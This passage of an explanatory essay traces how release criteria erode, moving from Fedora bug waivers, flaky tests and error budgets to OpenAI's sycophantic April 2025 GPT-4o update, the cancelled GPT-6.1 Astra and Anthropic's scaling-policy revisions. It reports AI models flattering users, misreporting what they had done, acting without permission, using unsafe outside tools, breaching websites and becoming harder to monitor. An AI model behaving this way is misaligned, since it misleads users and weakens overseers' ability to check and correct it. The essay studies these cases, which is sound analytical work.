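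Fedora's criteria required upgrades to work, and the Pi 4 was on the list of hardware that could block a release. The groups accepted the bug as a blocker the day after Smith reported it, then made four more decisions about it in the next year.

| Date | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2023 | Accepted as a blocker for Fedora 39 | It violated the upgrade criterion |
| 2 November 2023 | Waived until the Fedora 40 Beta | It was hard to fix, and a rushed repair seemed unwise |
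| 21 March 2024 | Waived again | Nobody had come up with a good fix |
| 18 April 2024 | Waived until the Fedora 41 Beta | It was difficult to fix |
| 12 September 2024 | Blocker status dropped | There was "no point in rolling this one from release to release" |

The first waiver was easy to defend. Developers had tried a quick fix, which failed. The bug left the computer undamaged and still running the old version, and Fedora's *Dnf system-upgrade can fail on Raspberry Pi* gave users a one-line workaround command.

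The later waivers had weaker justification. In February 2024 Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora's quality team, wrote that "we all kinda took our eye off this ball". The groups renewed the waiver in March because they reasoned that nothing had changed since the first one, and they asked a colleague to make sure nobody forgot the bug again. In May an automatic process closed the bug report because support for Fedora 38 had ended, and people had to reopen it.

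At Fedora's *F41 Beta Go/No-Go*, the groups dropped the bug's blocker status partly because they had no proposals for a proper fix, although the discussion on Smith's report contained some. In October 2023 one developer had suggested that Fedora stop checking the dates on package signatures and separately find a way to set the clock before an upgrade. Williamson asked for feedback on this in March 2024, but nobody in the thread gave any. In April a user described a small program he had written to set the clock during upgrades. These ideas may have had flaws, but Fedora also lacked a team that considered the bug its own. The developers of the upgrade software had said they could offer only bad workarounds and had moved the bug to a distribution-wide category.

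After Fedora dropped the blocker status, reports from five more people turned out to be duplicates of Smith's. In February 2026, a user who found upgrades to Fedora 43 still broken posted a few lines of configuration that ran the known workaround automatically at every shutdown. A developer wrote in March that he was working on a general fix, but the report was still open in May, two and a half years after the first waiver.

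Fedora may well have been right to stop treating this bug as a blocker, since it would make little sense to delay an operating system for everyone because of one small computer with a simple workaround. But if so, the criterion was too strict, and the groups could have changed it. Early in the discussion, one developer suggested requiring a hardware clock on supported machines, which would have openly excluded the Pi 4. Instead, the bug is now labeled "RejectedBlocker". Fedora also gives that label to bugs that never violated a criterion, so a researcher who counted known violations by label would miss this one.

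A blocker that delays a release is more likely to make people reconsider the criterion than one that is waived. *Fedora on Macs, or the lack thereof* (Corbet, 2016) reported that Fedora 25 slipped because some people could not install it alongside macOS, and that the delay led to questions about what the core criteria should be. Each waiver for the Raspberry Pi avoided a delay, which also removed much of the pressure to discuss those questions.

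### A deadline that produced a fix

Another waiver ended better, though not smoothly. Páral (2025) reported in *libdnf (DNF4) should read DNF5 repo overrides* that two of Fedora's tools for installing software had stopped sharing their settings. If an administrator switched off a software source with the command-line tool, users could still install from it through the graphical one. On 10 April 2025, Fedora (2025) waived this bug until the version 43 Beta because the planned fix was too large to add to version 42 so late. The groups approved version 42 less than half an hour later.

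Six days later, Williamson asked on Páral's report for a clear plan to address the bug by the new deadline. A developer soon wrote a smaller fix, and Williamson submitted it to Fedora as adamwill's *libdnf-0.74.0-6.fc43* (2025). It passed the automated tests, and Fedora added it during the Beta freeze, the period before a release when few changes other than blocker fixes are accepted.

This fix caused another bug. Peter (2025), a user, reported in *libdnf context is not reading and enforcing protected packages* that after he removed a font through the graphical tool, his computer restarted without a desktop. Fedora keeps lists of packages that users should not be able to remove. The tool now read more of these lists, but each list replaced the previous one instead of adding to it, so most packages lost their protection. One developer complained that someone had pushed the change through because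 of the freeze. Williamson replied that the first bug was also a blocker and needed a fix.

Both had a point, since the deadline made people act, which the Raspberry Pi's deadlines had not, but it also brought a risky change into Fedora at a bad time. The groups accepted the new bug as a blocker on condition that Fedora amend its criteria to cover protected packages. Páral proposed the amendment publicly the next day, and Fedora released a fix within a week. In this case Fedora made its criteria stricter in response to a specific bug, which anyone can read about.

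### When most red results are false alarms

Fedora's groups can debate each bug individually, but large software companies run too many automated tests to debate every failure. Google runs more than 50 million a day, according to *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021). Each test shows green if it passes and red if it fails. Some, which engineers call flaky tests, give different results on different runs of the same code, perhaps because two parts of a program finish in an unpredictable order or a network connection is slow.

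In 2016 Google reported that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree, and that about 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Google had worked hard to fix these tests, but its engineers introduced flakiness about as fast as they removed it. The figures may not describe Google today, though researchers were still citing them in 2021.

Google also found that larger tests were more likely to be flaky. When an engineer there sorted tests into equal groups by the size of the test program, size accounted for 82% of the variation in flakiness between the groups. The link is probably much weaker for individual tests, because averaging within groups hides the differences between tests. Larger tests usually exercise more of the product at once, so a launch gate may get its least reliable results from the tests that come closest to real use.

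An engineer who sees a test fail can reasonably assume that it is a false alarm. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests on every change, and 160 of them each fail by chance in 1% of runs. The probability that a good change passes every test is 0.99^160, or about 20%, so four out of five good changes fail at least one test. Suppose also that one change in 20 contains a real bug that the tests always catch. Out of 1,000 changes, 50 will fail because of a real bug and about 760 will fail only by chance. A change that fails therefore has about a 6% chance of containing a real bug.

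If a failure takes an hour to investigate, the engineer will waste that hour about 15 times out of 16. The engineer also has to do the investigating, while a missed bug mostly affects users and whoever has to trace it months later. Ignoring the failure is therefore reasonable for each engineer, but if everyone does it, all 50 bugs get through and the company gains nothing from running the tests.

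According to *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*, developers lose trust in unreliable tests, disregard them and add features that contain real failures. Parry (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Flaky Software Test Cases*, adds that a flaky test can still point to a genuine fault in the product. If two parts of a program sometimes finish in the wrong order during a test, they may do so for customers too. Engineers therefore cannot safely ignore all the failures in Google's 84%.

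Companies can reduce false alarms by repairing the tests. Ziftci and Cavalcanti, two Google engineers, developed a technique that automatically locates the causes of flakiness in the code. Rerunning the failed test is a quicker and more common remedy.

### Retries as a change of threshold

Many teams let a test pass if it succeeds in any of three attempts. In the example above, this cuts the share of good changes with a red result from 80% to about 0.02%, because a test that fails by chance 1% of the time will fail three times in a row only once in a million. A bug that makes the test fail every time will still produce a red result.

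Retrying failed tests can hide real bugs that appear only some of the time. If a test passes when any of its three attempts passes, it catches a bug only when the bug appears in all three. For a bug that appears in half of all runs, the probability of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the test misses the bug 87.5% of the time.

| How often the test fails | Chance of passing with one attempt | Chance of passing if one success in three is enough | Chance of passing if all three must succeed |
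|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.9999% | 97% |
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume the attempts are independent. If the team reruns the test on the same overloaded machine within a minute, the test may well fail for the same reason each time.

A test that runs once has an even chance of catching a bug that appears in 50% of runs. If the test gets up to three attempts and needs to pass only one, the bug must appear in about 79% of runs to have the same chance of being caught. The team has therefore raised the failure rate it tolerates, though the test and its written pass mark have not changed. Perhaps nobody thought of this as a decision about quality, because whoever added the retries was probably trying to stop false alarms from holding up everyone's work.

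Retries do less harm if the team keeps the result of every attempt. Suppose a test has failed in 1% of runs for a year, then fails in five of ten runs after a new change. That is very unlikely to be chance, so someone should look at the change. A system that records only the final result would show a pass before and after the change. A Fedora waiver at least records the bug and the reason for the exception, while a retry that eventually succeeds may leave no record of the failure.

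### How a broken build becomes normal

In his essay *Normalization of deviance* (2015), the software engineer Dan Luu describes how people get used to such failures. He once worked on an open-source project whose build, the automatic process of compiling and testing the code, was regularly broken. Other contributors told him that this was normal and that they were doing better than average, but when he compared the project with others, he found that it was among the worst. When he wrote that a build could pass nearly all the time with very little effort, many readers replied that he must work with exceptional programmers, since everyone else broke the build every week.

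These readers used their own workplaces as the baseline, much as NASA's engineers had judged new seal damage against earlier damage. Luu's example was easier to check because anyone could look at other projects' build records.

Luu also explains why new employees seldom correct the problem. They are often shocked by practices that everyone else takes for granted, but don't yet know whom to persuade or how to get anything changed. By the time they know this and have some influence, the practices seem ordinary to them, and they tell the next shocked newcomer that everybody knows about the problem. A company could ask people in their first few weeks which failures surprise them, and write down the answers.

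The essay is one practitioner's testimony. Luu leaves most of the companies unnamed and picked his examples because they were striking, so they can't show how common these habits are. He blames incentives as well as habit. In his experience, companies promote people for launching features and fixing emergencies, but seldom for preventing emergencies. An engineer who understands the danger of flaky tests and spends a month repairing them may lose a promotion to someone who ignored them.

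### Error budgets

Some companies that run online services try to settle the conflict between new features and reliability by agreeing on how much failure to allow. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2016) describe Google's method in *Site Reliability Engineering*. A team sets a target, such as keeping the service available 99.9% of the time, and treats the remaining 0.1% as an error budget that it can use up. Over four weeks, or 40,320 minutes, that budget is about 40 minutes of downtime. A team that counts requests instead of minutes could allow 1,000 failures per million.

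Under Steven Thurgood's sample policy in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), a companion to that book, a team can release as usual as long as the service has met its target over the past four weeks. If the service has overspent its budget, the team stops all releases until the service is back within the target. Suppose the service is down for 30 minutes on 1 March and 15 minutes on 20 March. The total of 45 minutes exceeds the budget, so releases stop on 20 March. On 29 March the first outage drops out of the four-week window, which leaves 15 minutes, and releases can resume.

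Thurgood's policy exempts two kinds of work from the freeze: fixes for problems of the highest priority and security fixes. Without these exceptions, the freeze could stop a team from repairing the fault that caused it. They also create a loophole, since a manager who wants to release a feature can try to have it classed as highest priority. Disagreements about the policy's calculations or required actions go to the chief technology officer. The policy also requires a written review of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, or about eight minutes of downtime in this case.

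The freeze improves on the shuttle's readiness reviews because an engineer who wants to hold back a release after an overspend does not have to prove that it is dangerous. The measured downtime is reason enough. The method suits failures that are fairly frequent, easy to measure and brief. It would not work for rare disasters, because a team could risk destroying its customers' data with every release and use none of its error budget until the data was lost.

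Near misses don't use up the error budget either. If an engineer deletes a database and a colleague happens to have copied it that morning, users may never notice, and the budget stays the same. The budget also doesn't record who was affected. Forty minutes of downtime at four in the morning uses as much of it as forty minutes during a hospital's busiest shift, unless the team counts failed requests instead of minutes. Even then, a failed search for a recipe counts the same as a failed search for a drug dose.

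*Site Reliability Engineering* also allows a team that is struggling to launch features to get more error budget by loosening its reliability target. This can be reasonable, since the first target was probably a guess, and effort spent reaching 99.9% is wasted if users are happy with 99.5%. But a team that has just overspent its budget has a strong motive to conclude that its users never needed 99.9%. Evidence from users, such as complaints and cancelled subscriptions, is a better reason to change the target than a feature waiting for release.

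Lowering the target from 99.9% to 99.5% increases the four-week budget from 40 minutes of downtime to about 202. The team with 45 minutes of downtime had spent 112% of its old budget but has spent only 22% of the new one, so it can release again the same day. If its dashboard shows only the percentage spent, a manager who looks at it a month later will think the service comfortably met its target.

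## GPT-4o in April 2025: testers' doubts outweighed by favourable metrics

OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. It later acknowledged that the updated model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

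OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention any doubts among OpenAI's staff. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI disclosed that some of its expert testers had been uneasy before the launch and that it had gone ahead anyway. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of an outage.

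In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave more detail about that decision in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that the update was known inside the company as HH.

### How the model learned to flatter

After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write replies to sample prompts and rates each reply using several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. It then adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. For the April update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often points to a real fault, but users also tend to reward replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward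 signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update also included changes to how the model used its memory of a user and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have made the model flatter users only in combination, so engineers could have tested each one properly and still missed the problem.

### The checks before launch

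Engineers made many candidate versions, kept a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety, and compared users' responses to them in an A/B test with a small share of users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one version, HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it every day. By then, the product team had made the rate of return an important measure of success.

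| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |
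| Hand testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it was slightly off |
| Test for flattery | Not part of the launch process | None |

The good A/B test result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model should do well in such a test.

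In an invented example, one update in ten is badly sycophantic, meaning that it tells people what they want to hear. Sound updates do well in the A/B test 70% of the time and sycophantic ones 90% of the time. Expert testers feel uneasy about 20% of sound updates and 70% of sycophantic ones. A good A/B result then raises the probability that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 12.5%. If the testers are also uneasy, and their judgement is independent of the A/B result, the probability rises to 33%. Because a good A/B result makes sycophancy slightly more likely, a manager who treats it as a reason to discount the testers is misreading the evidence, at least on this fault.

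### What the testers said

OpenAI and the Times describe the objection differently. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some had indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The Times reported a more specific objection from the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

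OpenAI had some reason to describe the warning as vague, and employees looking back on an embarrassing failure may remember it as clearer than it was. Their messages from that week would show how clear the warning was, but OpenAI has not published them.

The difference matters because developers can measure a fault once a tester can name it. OpenAI could have held the update for a few days, written a few hundred prompts containing bad ideas and counted how often each version praised them. Such a test was feasible, since its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI was still developing its own evaluation.

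OpenAI considered whether to withhold the GPT-4o update, which had good evaluations and A/B results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. A week later it described the decision as "the wrong call" and said that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measurements.

### A rollback to another flattering version

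On 29 April, OpenAI told users they were back on a version with "more balanced behavior". That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GG was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

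Withdrawing HH therefore restored the previous baseline without showing that it was acceptable. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases cannot show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis that would not have happened otherwise. But HH was in general use for only a few days, and the Times describes ChatGPT as a yes-man for some users throughout the spring and summer. If flattery contributed to those crises, much of the harm probably came from versions that OpenAI did not withdraw.

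### Was this erosion?

In April 2025, OpenAI had no rule about flattery that could have stopped the launch. Nobody at the company waived a written criterion, raised a threshold or rescored a failed test. Judged by this decision alone, its launch criteria were incomplete from the start and did not erode.

This was arguably still erosion. OpenAI had included hand testing in its process to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. If good results on those tests are enough to overrule the hand testers, the testers can stop only launches that would have failed anyway. Neither OpenAI nor the Times describes an earlier update that hand testers stopped, so hand testing may have lost its influence over time or may never have had any.

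The months before the launch look more like an accumulation of tolerated anomalies. According to OpenAI, staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it. GG was already too flattering, so HH would have seemed a smaller change when compared with GG than with a version from the previous year.

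OpenAI's decision also has a reasonable defence. Experienced testers can dislike a new style, and a company that stopped for every misgiving would release very little. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it has not disclosed how often testers had doubts about them. If they had objected to most of the updates and usually been wrong, it would have made sense to discount their doubts about this one. Unlike a shuttle launch, a bad update can also be reversed within a day or so, which makes it more tempting to release it and see what happens. But with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, even a few days of bad advice can reach a great many of them.

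The testers lacked standing because nothing in OpenAI's process required anyone to address their doubts before the launch. The burden of proof was on them, and they had only an impression of the model to set against the favourable metrics, much like the Thiokol engineers who could not quantify the danger of cold seals. OpenAI had not finished building the test that would have provided the evidence they needed.

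### The promise of May 2025

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to block launches on qualitative signals and to "formally consider" hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns. It also committed to adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, giving hands-on testing more weight, sometimes letting volunteers try a model before launch, and explaining the known limitations of even small updates.

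The wording would allow OpenAI to make the same decision again. A manager can formally consider a concern just by discussing it. A commitment to block a launch on qualitative signals is stronger, but OpenAI did not specify whose doubts would count, how many testers had to share them or who would decide. If OpenAI released an update that two of ten testers thought felt wrong, it would be unclear whether the company had broken its promise.

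### Sycophancy tests after the promise

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy before major launches. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, listed reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

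These were large improvements, and the measurements on real conversations make it less likely that OpenAI had merely tuned the model to its test prompts. The commentary's author still worried that training against obvious flattery could eventually teach models flattery too subtle for users to notice. In the published figures, OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with a model it already knew was too flattering. The figures don't show what score would have stopped the launch.

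When users later complained that GPT-5 felt too formal, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier". It told users that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality", according to a passage quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum. That comparison is useful for judging one update, but it could miss a gradual rise over several. If a test cannot detect an increase of less than 10%, five successive updates that each add 8% would all pass, and together they would raise a score of 0.052 to 0.076. Also comparing every update with the original GPT-5 would reveal the drift.

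OpenAI also extended its testing to emotional distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year, so although OpenAI now had better tests for flattery, its product team was still under pressure to improve the kind of metric that had favoured HH.

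OpenAI had intended to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, but removed it from ChatGPT only six months later, in February 2026. Silberling (2026) noted in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Keeping GPT-4o available did not break OpenAI's promise, which concerned new launches.

OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It seems to have taken small launches more seriously since then. When it changed an existing ChatGPT model in August 2026, it published *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which included results on disallowed content and mental health and its first dedicated tests for users under 18. It ran the safety tests at the model's lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way.

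### A launch that OpenAI stopped

The best evidence that behaviour can now block a release came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff reported in The Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026) that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes continued without asking permission or turned to outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in both areas and was not reliable enough to release.

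Deception was one of the behaviours that OpenAI tested in early 2025 mainly to track progress. Eighteen months later, it contributed to the company's decision to withhold a major product. The company gave up something valuable by doing so. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Jain on the trade-off between keeping a model within its task and keeping it from becoming lazy when it meets an obstacle.

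The cancellation is a poor test of the promise about qualitative evidence, however. Kanchwala reported in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, so the people who wanted to stop it had measurements to cite. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. Kobie notes that it had recently admitted its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites. In a quieter month, OpenAI would have found it harder to cancel a release that looked safe on every metric.

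A regression from the previous model does not always stop a launch either. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that September, OpenAI disclosed that the model's "monitorability" had decreased compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, so its misbehaviour would be harder to detect. OpenAI released the model and added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever it used tools for outside customers. That may have been a sensible way to manage the risk, but it leaves outsiders unsure why one regression called for an extra safeguard and the others for cancellation.

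Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision to halt the rollout but pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what its two areas of concern meant. He wanted a way to find out how the company had decided, and independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem might not fix its cause.

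The safety committee of OpenAI's board can delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) treats this as limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to oversee the company. The quoted testimony does not link either request to a tester's doubts about a model's behaviour.

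OpenAI has therefore kept part of its promise by measuring sycophancy and cancelling at least one model because of its behaviour. The public record cannot show whether the company now stops launches when expert testers are uneasy but the metrics look good. Such a delay might never become public, and a decision to overrule the testers might not either, unless the update failed as visibly as HH did.

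## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: thresholds and tests revised as models improved

OpenAI promised only after a failure that it would block launches over bad behaviour, and it did not say whose doubts would count. Its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had tried to settle such questions in advance. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous capabilities, how to test for them and what the company would do if a model had them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that this was the first safety framework of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy.

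### The design of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the numbered biosafety levels used by laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. These safeguards included protection against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

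To test for self-copying, Anthropic listed five example tasks, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended computers. Each would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Allowing retries made this test stricter, because successes counted toward the threshold, whereas in software testing retries make it easier for a faulty product to get through. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeded in only 10% of them would have a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of passing a given task and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five.

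Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning before a model became dangerous. It measured progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests were supposed to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model, and Anthropic would repeat them whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A model just below the trigger point in one round could therefore reach at most four times that point by the next, less than the six times at which it would be dangerous.

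If a model reached a test's warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too strict, it had to write new tests and update the policy before resuming. Otherwise it would wait for the safeguards. Anthropic summarized this as a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures.

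| Clause | September 2023 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | No dangerous models without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels" | Promised only in situations that depend on competitors |
| Reckless competitors | Loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency" | May lower safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Stronger safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |
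| Capability tests | Named tests with a sixfold buffer, at least every three months | A written case that the model is far enough from the threshold, with full assessments up to six months apart | Risk reports every three to six months, plus analysis of much more capable models |
| Next safety level | Define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Promise dropped in March 2025 | No lists of safeguards for future levels |

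### First corrections and a list of departures

The October 2024 revision removed self-copying as a trigger for ASL-3. Reaching the self-copying threshold would instead prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. In the changelog of its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that it originally wanted "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats", but later concluded that self-copying at the level it first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

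This criterion probably deserved to change. NASA's engineers knew what an O-ring was for, so they recognized hot gas on the rubber as a sign that something had gone wrong, but nobody in 2023 knew which computer tasks would separate a harmless model from a dangerous one. Anthropic said so before it had any commercial reason to relax the test. It called the five tasks placeholders that would "almost certainly change substantially", and said its ideas about ASL-4 were so speculative that the final version would probably look quite different. A company that never revised such guesses would spend its safety effort on the wrong things.

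Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance. Instead, its staff would make a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The people who wanted to release the model still had the burden of proof. But outsiders could no longer compare a score with a published pass mark, so more depended on who judged the case.

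With this revision, Anthropic published a list of occasions on which it had not followed the policy to the letter.

| Departure | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days late | Extended the interval from three months to six |
| It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy | Rewrote the ambiguous rule |
| Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step | Began tracking such gaps |
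| Tests in one domain were not designed to provide the sixfold buffer | Acknowledged in the new policy that it could not predict the buffer confidently |

Few outsiders could have discovered any of these four lapses, and disclosing a three-day delay makes it easier to believe that a company is not hiding a three-month one. Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk. The missing testing techniques matter most, though they look least worrying on paper, because a test can only show what a model did under the conditions the testers tried.

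If a model fails a task without step-by-step reasoning but would have succeeded with it, the test makes the model look safer than it is. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes the general point that such tests establish only the least a model can do.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule to fit what it had done. It doubled the testing interval because it found that testing every three months forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, but that is a large change in response to a three-day delay.

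Since 2026 the policy has required Anthropic's regular risk reports to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards the company has described. The board receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible violations, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic may publicly disclose a confirmed violation that affects safety, but does not have to.

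### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

On 31 March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It explained in the changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its website included the new promise but not the one it replaced.

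Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not defined ASL-4 as promised. Anthropic replied that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. It did, but Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define the tests that would give early warning of them. Listing the deleted promise beside the new one on the website might have shortened the dispute.

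The second change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, and reduced the range of insiders whom the ASL-3 safeguards had to stop from stealing the model. The security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to the systems that process model weights, and all insiders compromised by a state.

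Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger ASL-3 covered. For weapons, it was most worried about many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For models that could automate AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft.

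The first reason is fairly convincing, but the second is weaker because a thief could use a stolen research model to speed up a less careful AI programme. ASL-3 security also had to be good enough for every later model until one reached the next threshold. Outside criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that does not defend against insiders may also be less secure against outsiders.

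Critics also objected to the timing. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard, it is hard to see why the company needed to change the wording a week before the standard first applied. The public record does not establish that Anthropic was ever in breach, and it could have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a lower bar, which matches the May edit and which he thinks Anthropic probably met.

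NASA signed its waiver for the booster joint a week before the flight that needed it. But a waiver leaves the rule in place, whereas Anthropic changed the standard for every later model as well. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, though, so critics could debate its substance within days.

### The commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), began by committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks all leading AI developers should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections. Stronger protections for future models, such as security against theft by the most capable states, are now recommendations for the industry, and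 Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Some promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if every competitor that will soon have such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are worse. In April 2026 the company added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

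Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were careless, but now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. In 2023 it had rejected any comparison with competitors, writing that the danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk.

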